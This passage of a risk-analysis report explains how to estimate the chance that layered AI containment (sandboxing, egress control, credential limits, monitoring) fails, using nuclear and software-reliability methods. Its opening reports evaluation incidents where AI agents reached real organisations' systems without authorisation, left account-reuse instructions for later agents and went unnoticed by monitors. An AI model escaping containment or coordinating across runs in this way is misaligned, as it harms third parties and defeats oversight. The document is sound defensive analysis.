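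The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Because of both problems, the 122 runs contain less information than 122 independent trials would, so the interval is too narrow.

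Anthropic's review of its own tests produced a much lower figure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is a rate of about 0.00004, or one in 23,500 runs. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, although Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents.

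Most of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. All of AISI's runs had internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which access was possible. The post doesn't give the number of runs that had a live connection or the number in which a model looked for a way out. If only 600 had a live connection, for example, the rate among them would be 1%, and the 0.00004 would mainly reflect how rarely the configuration was wrong. Four of the six runs also came from the same evaluation and affected the same organisation, so the six are not separate pieces of evidence.

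### Attempts that nobody noticed

The earliest Anthropic incident dated from April, but Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. Until then, neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the test machines had internet access. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

An analyst looking at the same 141,006 runs before the review would have counted no breaches. The rule of three would have given her an upper bound of 0.00002 on the breach rate, half the rate the review later found. Her arithmetic would have been correct, but she would have wrongly assumed that no breaches had occurred because none had been reported.

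Unnoticed attempts can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts and isolation stops 950, so its failure probability is 0.05. If the operator notices all 50 escapes but only 200 of the blocked attempts, she calculates 50/250, or 0.2. If she notices all the blocked attempts but only five of the escapes, she calculates 5/955, or about 0.005. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40.

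The failure probability of monitoring is harder to estimate, because the attempts it misses do not appear in its own records. Estimating it requires a second source, such as a later review of everything the agents did. If the review finds 50 attempts and only 30 had raised an alarm, the estimate is 20/50, or 0.4. This assumes that the attempts the review found were typical of all attempts. If the review missed the same subtle attempts that monitoring did, the true failure probability is higher.

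### Expert judgment

Where tests and counts are missing, an analyst can ask people who know the system, using a structured method called elicitation. The analyst breaks the problem into steps the experts have some experience of, then asks for a middle value, a range and the reasons for each step.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered expert judgments of probability necessary and appropriate in the Reactor Safety Study. They compared these judgments to racetrack odds, which agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. The study's experts estimated the probabilities of individual steps in an accident, not the overall probability of a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues were more worried about events nobody had experience with, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel.

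Estimates of how likely containment is to fail should have wide ranges. The people who make them judge systems that change within months, and they get much less feedback than bettors, who see the result of every race and can learn from their mistakes.

Suppose an expert gives 0.02 as her middle value for egress control and is 90% sure that the true figure is between 0.004 and 0.1, a factor of five either way. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve, fits this answer. The Reactor Safety Study used this distribution almost everywhere. The median is 0.02, but the mean is about 0.032, because the high values raise it by more than the low values reduce it. An analyst needs the mean to calculate the expected number of breaches. Lewis and colleagues found that some readers had mistaken the study's medians for means and so underestimated its predicted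 failure rates.

An analyst can carry such ranges through the event tree with Monte Carlo propagation, which means repeatedly drawing every input at random, as in the preprint on losing control of AI. If all four figures in the invented system are medians with a factor-of-five range, the breach probability has a median of 0.00001, a 90% range from 0.0000004 to 0.00025, and a mean more than six times the median.

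As in the preprint, the range is too narrow if the errors are all in the same direction. If one expert underestimated all four failure probabilities by a factor of five, the true breach probability would be 0.00625, which is 625 times the median estimate. The top of the 90% range is only 25 times the median.

### One uncertain number used for two layers

Analysts sometimes have to use the same uncertain probability for two layers. For example, credential limits and monitoring might both depend on how well the agent can pass for an ordinary user, which nobody has measured. Even if the layers fail independently at any given level of that skill, uncertainty about it raises the average probability that both fail.

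Suppose both layers have the same failure probability, which the analyst considers equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. The average is 0.1 for each layer, and multiplying the averages gives 0.01. But because the layers have the same probability, the probability that both fail is either 0.01², which is 0.0001, or 0.19², which is 0.0361. The average of those two is 0.0181, 81% more than the product of the averages.

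The general result follows from the definition of variance, which is the mean of p² minus the square of the mean of p. Rearranging gives:

mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p

In the example, the variance is 0.09², or 0.0081, which is the difference between 0.0181 and 0.01. An uncertain parameter always has a positive variance, so sharing one between layers raises the average product. With the lognormal range from the egress example, sharing the parameter between two layers multiplies the average product by about 2.6.

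The effect grows with the number of layers. For four layers that each have an average failure probability of 0.1, multiplying the averages gives a breach probability of 0.0001. If all four share a failure probability that is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the average breach probability is about 0.00065, more than six times as high.

Risk analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises when the failure probabilities of several layers depend on the same unknown value, even if the layers share no component or event. A Monte Carlo simulation handles it correctly if it draws that value once per run and uses it for every layer that depends on it. If the simulation draws a separate value for each layer, it leaves out the correlation, and the error can't be seen in the output.

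### Absolute numbers or comparisons

Nuclear engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether estimates of this kind can support absolute claims, such as "one breach in 100,000 attempts", or only comparisons between designs. Lewis and colleagues thought the method was sound but could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They considered the study's stated error margin, a factor of five, too narrow.

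One of their examples shows how arbitrary an absolute figure can be. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which help shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods were independent, the answer would be 0.0001 cubed, or 10^−12. If one rod failure in a hundred involved all three, it would be 10^−6. The study took the geometric mean of the two, 10^−9, which is hundreds of times lower than their ordinary average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". When data is this thin, they preferred that analysts give upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure.

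The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the findings. Its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) saying that the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The commission's staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs, as long as they considered the criticisms. They could estimate absolute failure probabilities for parts of a plant only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a deliberately cautious analysis.

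Some in the industry thought the study had been too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The two reviews therefore agreed that the study had claimed too much precision, but disagreed about whether its bias was known.

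Twenty-five years after the Lewis review, the engineer George Apostolakis defended the method in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003), a working paper that appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2004. He argues that the method's purpose is to understand how a system can fail and which failures matter most. He says decisions should be "risk-informed, not risk-based", meaning that estimates add to traditional safety requirements without replacing them. He also says that experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower.

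His best evidence comes from the space shuttle's auxiliary power units. A traditional analysis listed 106 failure scenarios as critical. A probabilistic assessment found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the risk of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those 20 weren't on the critical list. Engineers could use that result to set priorities even if the estimated total probability was wrong.

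Apostolakis also discusses absolute estimates for the shuttle as a whole. Critics cited old studies that put the probability of failure as low as one in 100,000 flights, although two shuttles had been lost in 113 flights. An early probabilistic assessment had put the risk of losing the vehicle between one in 230 and one in 76. The observed rate of about one in 57 is slightly above that range, but a risk of one in 76 would give about a 44% chance of at least two losses in 113 flights. A risk of one in 100,000 would give a chance of less than one in a million. The losses could therefore discredit the one-in-100,000 estimate, but only because the shuttle failed often enough to provide a test. An estimate of 0.00001 for containment failure would be much harder to check, especially if the model changed every few months.

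Apostolakis acknowledges that current methods do not handle operators' mistakes during an accident well, and he credits analysts for not rushing to assign failure rates to software as if it were a black box. The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the critics he was answering, had complained in 2000 that plant risk studies assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than experience showed. Most containment layers are software, and monitoring also depends on people, so these weaknesses are serious limitations when applying the method to AI.

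He also insists on independent peer review before anyone uses the results. Alexander, of the University of York, objects that such defences depend on telling good risk assessments from bad ones, which is itself a "black art". The objection is stronger for AI containment because reviewers have fewer incidents to check an estimate against.

Using the estimates only to compare designs does not solve the problem either, because errors cancel only if they affect both designs in roughly the same way. Suppose design A has the four layers from the earlier example, which each let through one attempt in ten but all open to the same administrator's key, and design B has three layers with the same failure rate. Multiplying the failure rates gives a breach probability of 0.0001 for A and 0.001 for B, so A looks ten times safer. But the shared key raises A's probability to about 0.01, which makes B ten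 times safer if its layers really are independent. Comparing two versions of the same system, such as one with faster alarms than the other, is less prone to this error because most of the shared causes are the same in both.

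## When failure probabilities may be multiplied

Multiplying would have given the right answer for design A if each layer failed at its usual rate even on attempts that had defeated every earlier layer. Showing that each pair of layers is independent does not establish this. Suppose two layers each fail on a random half of attempts, independently of each other, and a third fails exactly when the first two both work or both fail. Any two of these layers fail together on a quarter of attempts, so every pair is independent. But the third layer always fails when the first two do, so all three fail together on a quarter of attempts, while multiplying gives an eighth.

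### Limits that hold under any dependence

The layers' individual failure rates limit the probability of a breach, even if an analyst doesn't know how the layers depend on each other. Suppose the analyst tests every layer of the invented four-layer system against the same 10,000 attempts. Isolation fails on 500 of them, egress control on 200, and credential limits and monitoring on 1,000 each. A breach requires all four to fail on the same attempt, so there can be at most 200 breaches. That happens if the other three layers all fail whenever egress control does, but there could also be no breaches, because the layers could fail on different attempts.

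In general, if n layers have failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

The chance that at least one layer works cannot exceed the sum of the layers' separate chances of working, and this sets the lower limit. The limit matters only for very poor layers. For example, two layers that each fail on 60% of attempts must fail together on at least 20%. With four layers, the lower limit is above 0 only if the failure probabilities add up to more than 3. In the invented system they add up to 0.27, so the lower limit is 0.

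The breach probability is therefore between 0 and 0.02. The upper end is one breach in 50 attempts, 2,000 times the multiplicative estimate of 0.00001. *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI guardrails (Eslamimehr, 2026), gives the same upper limit for a set of detectors that must all miss a dangerous request for it to get through. Eslamimehr calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because detectors that share training data, base models or infrastructure tend to fail together.

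The upper limit is valid only if each failure rate is measured over all attempts. In the earlier example, where half of all escapes land on the machine that enforces the network rules, isolation and egress control fail together on 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, of attempts. That exceeds the limit of 0.02 because the 0.02 came from tests inside intact sandboxes. If egress control fails on 2% of attempts from intact sandboxes and 50% of attempts that escape the sandbox, its overall failure rate is 0.044.

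An analyst who has good reason to think some layers are independent can narrow the range. If isolation and egress control might be completely dependent, but the other two layers are independent of them and of each other, the upper limit is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0002. That is still 20 times the multiplicative estimate.

### Correlation between two layers

Data on how often two layers fail together can replace the limits with an estimate. The correlation coefficient, ρ, measures the tendency of two failures to coincide. It is 0 if the failures are independent, positive if they coincide more often than that, and negative if they coincide less often. For two layers:

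P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If isolation (failure probability 0.05) and egress control (0.02) fail independently, they fail together with probability 0.001. A correlation of 0.1 adds 0.1 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 0.003, which raises the joint probability to about 0.004. In 10,000 attempts, that means about 40 joint failures instead of 10. If the other two layers are independent, the breach probability rises from 0.00001 to about 0.00004.

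A correlation of 0.1 is stronger than it sounds, because two layers with different failure rates can't have a correlation of 1. The maximum for this pair is about 0.62, reached when isolation fails every time egress control does. The same correlation also increases the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would fail together once in a million attempts if they were independent, but about once in 10,000 with a correlation of 0.1.

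Eslamimehr wants developers to estimate these correlations from red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system. That works for two layers if the exercises produce enough joint failures to count. For three or more, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the layers fail together, as the three-layer example shows. An analyst also can't tell from a single coefficient why the failures are dependent, and so can't tell whether the dependence will stay the same when the attempts change.

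### Why components built separately fail together

N-version programming is a method for making software more reliable. Separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. In a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why versions written separately generally would not fail independently, although supporters of the method had expected them to.

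Their model gives every input a difficulty, θ, which is the proportion of all the programmers who might have done the job whose programs would fail on that input. If two programmers are picked at random and work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a given input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The same formula applies to state-of-knowledge correlation, but the variance here comes from real differences between inputs, not from the analyst's ignorance. Multiplying the two average failure rates would therefore give the wrong answer even if she knew both exactly.

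The same reasoning applies to containment, with attempts in place of inputs. Suppose 10% of attempts are hard to stop, and each of two layers fails on them with probability 0.91. The other 90% are easy, and each layer fails on them with probability 0.01. Each layer's average failure probability is 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.1, so multiplying the two averages gives a 0.01 probability that both fail. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 0.083, more than eight times as high.

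These two layers need not share any component, and neither affects the other. They fail independently among hard attempts and also among easy ones. But 91% of the first layer's failures happen on hard attempts, so an attempt that gets past the first layer is probably hard for the second one too. Once the first layer has failed, the second layer's failure probability is about 0.83 instead of 0.1. Adding more layers of the same sort helps very little. Four of them would all fail on about 6.9% of attempts, nearly 700 times the 0.01% that multiplying their failure probabilities gives.

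Eckhardt and Lee proved that, in their model, failures are independent only if the difficulty is the same for practically every input. They illustrate the effect of small variation with two coins that each come up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 obtained by multiplying.

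The error can be large even when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs have no difficulty, the rest have a difficulty of at most 0.1, and an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, but because difficulty varies, seventeen are needed.

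Majority voting can do worse than a single program if there are inputs that most programmers would get wrong. In layered containment, any one layer can stop an attempt without a majority, so an extra layer cannot raise the breach probability unless it weakens another layer.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. The best-known evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a program once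 it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different set of tests for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran each on the same million random inputs and compared its output with that of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

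Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their individual failure rates imply only about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed at once.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability, P, that more than one program would fail on an input if failures were independent. Over n inputs, the number of coincident failures, K, would then have a binomial distribution, which is close to a bell curve when n is a million. They measured the distance between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations:

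z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. The result was 100.51.

In one case, a program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of those inputs and on 613 others. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Using the Irvine program as a backup would not have prevented any of the Virginia program's 323 failures.

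Programmers working separately can produce such an overlap by making the same mistake. Each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a gap in the programmers' understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear.

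A second version was still well worth having. In the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If one correct program were enough, as one working layer is enough to contain an agent, adding the second program would have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 54. Multiplying the separate rates would have predicted a factor of about 1,900. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages. Groups of three programs with a majority vote were about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

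### The criticism and the reply

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process": they had used classroom programmers, done too little testing and chosen a small problem that left limited room for different solutions. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous version of the method would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also said that their own later experiment, with six programs in six languages, had produced different results.

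Knight and Leveson answered about five years after their first publication, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates, but conceded that one of those experiments might have used unusually difficult inputs. They also found no evidence that the six-language experiment had tested independence. Its reports counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, and Knight and Leveson thought it left less room for diversity than their own short one.

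Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included Kelly, one of their critics. The group analysed 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson agreed that using students limited all these experiments, but doubted that professionals would make fewer coincident errors. They noted that one participant with more than ten years' professional experience had made errors that coincided with those of a student with none.

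The reply argues convincingly that separately written programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. The critics had no statistical test that supported independence, and two experiments had rejected it. They had better reason to question whether the effect would be the same size in large professional systems, but Knight and Leveson had said in the original paper that their result might not extend to other programs. The argument continued for years, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

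Language models can now write code cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many versions of a program from one specification. If the same model writes all of them, its characteristic mistakes will probably appear in several versions. The same concern applies when a developer uses one model to write the code for several containment layers.

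### Deliberate diversity

The model of Eckhardt and Lee assumes that all versions come from the same population of programmers, so an input that is difficult for one version is equally difficult for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. They considered versions that teams develop with deliberately different methods, so that each method, A or B, has its own difficulty for every input:

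P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two deliberately different versions can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of all attempts exploit flaws in the operating system and the other half misuse addresses on the allowed list. One layer fails on 19% of the first group and 1% of the second, while another fails on 1% of the first and 19% of the second. Each layer fails on 10% of attempts overall, and multiplying these rates gives 0.01. But in each group, the chance that both layers fail is 0.19 × 0.01, so the overall probability is 0.0019, less than a fifth of the product. If both layers had been weak against the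 same group, the probability would have been 0.0181.

This model suits containment better than the earlier one, because isolation and egress control do different jobs by different means. It is therefore reasonable to expect their weaknesses to differ, but there is little reason to expect the covariance to be zero or negative. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's experimental data, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. A source of difficulty that affects every layer, such as the skill of the AI system, could easily outweigh the differences between the layers.

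If one method produces much less reliable versions than the other, a pair with one version from each may fail together more often than two versions from the better method. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines another trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. For example, if a developer tests two layers with the same collection of attacks and fixes every weakness they reveal, the remaining weaknesses may be mostly against attacks missing from the collection, and both layers may share them.

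### Shared causes, cascades and common exposure

Layers can fail together for different reasons, any of which can produce the same joint failure probability. The reason determines how an analyst should change the event tree and what a developer can do about joint failures.

A shared cause, such as a leaked administrator's key, directly disables several layers. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers often summarize the effect of shared causes in a single number, such as the beta factor or the common-cause probability γ. The remedy is to remove the cause or stop the layers from sharing it.

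In a cascade, the failure of one layer makes the failure of another more likely. For example, an agent that escapes the sandbox may rewrite the network rules on the machine it has reached. Cascades often run in only one direction, since a failure of egress control may not weaken the sandbox. The event tree represents a cascade with a conditional probability. Moving the network rules to a separate machine would prevent this cascade, even if the sandbox still failed as often as before.

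Common exposure means that the layers face the same conditions, some of which are hard for all of them. The layers can then fail together without any part breaking or one failure causing the other. The varying-difficulty model describes this case, and Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning beyond software, to redundant components in general, whose failure probabilities vary with their environment. An analyst can divide attempts into classes of similar difficulty, multiply the layers' failure probabilities within each class, and average the results, weighted by how common each class is. This works only if the layers are independent within each class.

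A developer can tell a cascade from common exposure with an experiment. Suppose egress control fails on 2% of all attempts but on 30% of those that have already escaped the sandbox. Testers could open the sandbox for a random sample of attempts, leaving the agent in the same position as a real escape would. If egress control then fails on about 30% of the sample, the escape itself is causing the failures, and the developer should separate the two layers. If it still fails on only 2%, the attempts that escape without the testers' help are probably hard for both layers to stop, and separating the layers would make little difference.

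## Calculating the effect of a common cause

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole where cables passed through a wall. According to a follow-up bulletin from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they used a candle flame to check the airflow through a temporary seal, and the seal caught fire. The fire started in the cable spreading room, below the control room that two reactors shared.

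NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* puts the start of the fire at about 12:20. About 20 minutes later, the operator saw the controls and instruments behaving strangely, especially those for emergency cooling. The operator shut the reactor down at 12:51, and three minutes later the plant lost electrical boards that powered some of the reactor's cooling systems.

The plant had two redundant divisions of safety equipment. Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits serving both were failing and that control panel lights gave wrong indications. The operators had to lower the reactor's pressure so that a makeshift arrangement with a condensate booster pump could cool the core. According to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems and most of the other's.

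If each division failed on one demand in 1,000, multiplying the two probabilities would give one double failure in a million demands. That figure leaves out a fire that damages the cables of both divisions, which can happen however reliable the pumps are. The fire also created the demand, because it led the operator to shut down the reactor, which then needed cooling from the systems the fire was damaging. An analyst who took the shutdown frequency from one set of records and the failure probabilities from routine tests would miss that connection too.

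In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required nuclear plants to separate the cables of a safety system from those of its backup, or to insulate them heavily. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98* says that about two decades later, inspectors found that many reactors still did not comply. A rule against a common cause is therefore a poor reason to leave that cause out of the calculation.

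### Named causes and unnamed ones

An analyst can add a known shared cause to the fault trees as a basic event. For Browns Ferry, "fire in the cable spreading room" would appear in the tree for each division, just as the flawed proxy in the invented containment system appeared under both egress control and credential limits. This method is more informative because the analyst can see which layers the cause defeats and what would happen without it.

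Engineers use parametric models to account for causes the analyst has not thought of. These models estimate how often components fail together without identifying the cause. Zitrou (2006), in *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures*, gives the example of a system with three components, at least two of which must work. Component 1 can fail alone, with component 2, with component 3, or with both, and likewise for the other components. The system then has seven minimal cut sets: three pairs of separate failures, three shared failures of two components, and one shared failure of all three. A parametric model gives the probabilities of the shared failures from a few numbers.

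An analyst can use both methods in one study, using named events for the causes she knows and parameters for the rest. The parameters must then exclude the named causes. If she estimates the parameters from records that include cable fires and also draws a cable fire in the tree, she counts the same failures twice.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest parametric model, which Zitrou credits to Fleming, dates from the same year as the fire and is still among the most popular. It assumes that a component fails either alone or together with all its redundant partners. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of the component's failures in which all its partners fail too.

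Take two identical components that each fail with probability p. A shared failure has probability βp, and each component fails alone with probability (1 − β)p. Both are down if the shared failure happens or if each fails alone. Adding the two probabilities, which is the rare-event approximation again, gives:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.1, the results are:

| Failure probability of each component | If failures were independent | Beta-factor model | Ratio | Share of double failures due to the shared cause |
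|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 1.8 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 11 | 93% |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 101 | 99% |

As components become more reliable, a shared cause accounts for a larger share of double failures. If each component fails a tenth as often, the probability that both fail independently falls by a factor of 100, but the probability that both fail from the shared cause falls only by a factor of ten.

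Even this assumes that β stays the same as the components improve. Suppose instead that an engineer starts with the components in the top row and eliminates 90% of their separate failures without changing the shared cause. Each component now fails with probability 0.019 instead of 0.1, and β rises from 0.1 to 0.53. Both components fail together with probability 0.0101, so reducing each component's failure probability by a factor of about five has reduced the pair's by less than half.

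To estimate β, an analyst divides the number of shared component failures by the total number of component failures. The model needs only β and p, whatever the number of components, but Zitrou points out that this simplicity has a drawback. The model assumes that every shared failure disables the whole group, so a group of four has the same shared-failure probability whether it needs one working component or three. She describes the model as pessimistic and says analysts often use it as a crude cut-off.

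### Alpha factors and multiple Greek letters

Two extensions allow for causes that make some components fail but not others. Both start from counts of events, so the same invented records can illustrate both. In these records, operators of many identical three-pump systems have logged 100 failure events. Of these, 95 involved one pump, three involved two pumps and two involved all three, for a total of 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 pump failures.

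In the alpha-factor model, αₖ is the fraction of events that involved exactly k pumps, so here α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.02.

The multiple-Greek-letter model describes failures in terms of a single pump. Its β, the probability that a pump's failure is shared with at least one other pump, is 12/107, or about 0.11. Its next parameter, the probability that a shared failure also includes the third pump, is 6/12, or 0.5. Engineers usually call this parameter γ, but this report calls it g to distinguish it from the unrelated common-cause probability γ.

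If each pump fails with probability p, the two models give the probability that all three fail from a shared cause as:

β × g × p = 3α₃ / (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃) × p

The two sides are equal because they come from the same records. With p = 0.001, the result is about 0.000056. The beta-factor model with the same β would give 0.00011, twice as much, because it treats every shared failure as a failure of all three pumps. Assuming independent failures would give one in a billion, so using a parametric model matters far more than which one is used.

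The models differ more in how they handle uncertainty. Zitrou notes that the usual statistics for the multiple-Greek-letter model treat the 107 pump failures as independent, although 12 of them came in groups. This overstates how much evidence the data provide. The alpha-factor model avoids the problem because it counts each event once. In both models, the ratios can be estimated from failure records alone, but estimating p also requires knowing how many demands the pumps faced.

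### Pumps and security layers

Shared failures are so rare that one plant's records contain too few to estimate these parameters. Regulators and operators therefore pool records from different countries in the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange, and Zitrou designed her model to fit that database. Pooling makes sense because diesel generators in different plants are similar. According to a report on the commission's standard plant models, the components in a common-cause group usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment.

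The models also assume symmetry within a group, meaning that all components have the same failure probability and every pair is equally likely to fail together. The layers of a containment system meet neither condition. In the invented system, isolation fails with probability 0.05 and egress control with probability 0.02. With a β of 0.1, the probability of a shared failure is 0.005 when calculated from isolation's failure probability and 0.002 when calculated from egress control's, but a shared failure is a single event and can have only one probability. Some pairs of layers are also much more likely to fail together than others, for instance because they run on the same machine.

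β is especially hard to estimate for software, even in the nuclear industry. Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, adapt the beta-factor model to software that controls reactor safety systems. They warn that their results rest on very limited design information and test data and only demonstrate the method. AI developers, who replace their models and sandboxes within months, are unlikely to have better data. An analyst who applied a β of 0.1 from pumps to containment would have a precise number but little evidence for it.

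Zitrou's own approach suggests a better starting point for unlike layers. She splits a shared failure into a root cause, such as a maintenance error, and a coupling factor, which lets the cause spread between components. To calculate the rate of shared failures, she multiplies the rate of each root cause by the probability that it spreads, then adds the results. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) discusses a related way of bringing causes into the alpha factors.

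Suppose a developer's staff make 20 configuration errors a year, 5% of which disable every layer, and leak two administrator keys a year, 25% of which open every layer. The system then has 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 shared failures a year on average. These numbers are also invented, but a developer could look for them in its own records. The calculation does not require the layers to be alike.

### The floor under a breach estimate

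Assigning a probability directly to the shared cause is simpler when the layers are of different kinds. Eslamimehr does this for detectors of dangerous requests, and his proof applies to any set of layers that must all fail before a breach occurs.

Let B be the event that a shared cause is at work, with a probability of at most γ. When B is absent, the layers fail independently, and the product of their failure probabilities is at most Π. By the rules of conditional probability:

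P(all fail) = P(B) × P(all fail given B) + P(not B) × P(all fail given not B)

The analyst knows nothing about how the layers behave when B is present, so she has to allow for the worst case, in which they all fail and the second factor is 1. The last factor is at most Π. This gives:

P(all fail) ≤ P(B) + (1 − P(B)) × Π

Because Π cannot exceed 1, the right-hand side never falls as P(B) rises. Replacing P(B) with its maximum therefore gives a valid bound:

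P(all fail) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × Π

Suppose a developer wants to certify (prove from these assumptions) that the breach probability is at most a target δ. The bound must then be at most δ, which is impossible if γ is greater than δ, because Π cannot be negative. If γ is less than δ, the product of the layers' failure probabilities, Π, must be at most (δ − γ)/(1 − γ). Improving the layers or adding more of them reduces Π, but neither can bring the certified bound below γ.

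In the running example, Π is 0.00001. If γ is 0.001, the estimate becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or 0.00101, about 101 times the multiplicative estimate. The system goes from one breach in 100,000 attempts to one in about 990. Building it up layer by layer shows where the benefit stops:

| Layers in place | Multiplicative estimate | With γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| Isolation and egress control | 0.001 | 0.0020 |
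| The first two and credential limits | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| All four | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| All four and a fifth layer that fails on one attempt in ten | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |

The fifth layer reduces the breach probability by a factor of ten in the multiplicative estimate, but by less than 1% when the calculation includes the shared cause.

The last row assumes that the shared cause also defeats the fifth layer. If the new layer were immune to that cause but still failed on one attempt in ten, the breach probability would fall to about 0.0001. This does not contradict the corollary, because γ is the probability that a shared cause defeats all the layers, and this cause no longer counts toward γ once the immune layer is added.

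A shared cause of this size would be easy to overlook. If the layers' failure probabilities are overall rates, a γ of 0.001 accounts for 2% of isolation's failures, 5% of egress control's, and 1% each for credential limits and monitoring. An engineer who reviewed each layer's failures separately would rank the shared cause near the bottom for every layer, although it produces about 99% of the breaches.

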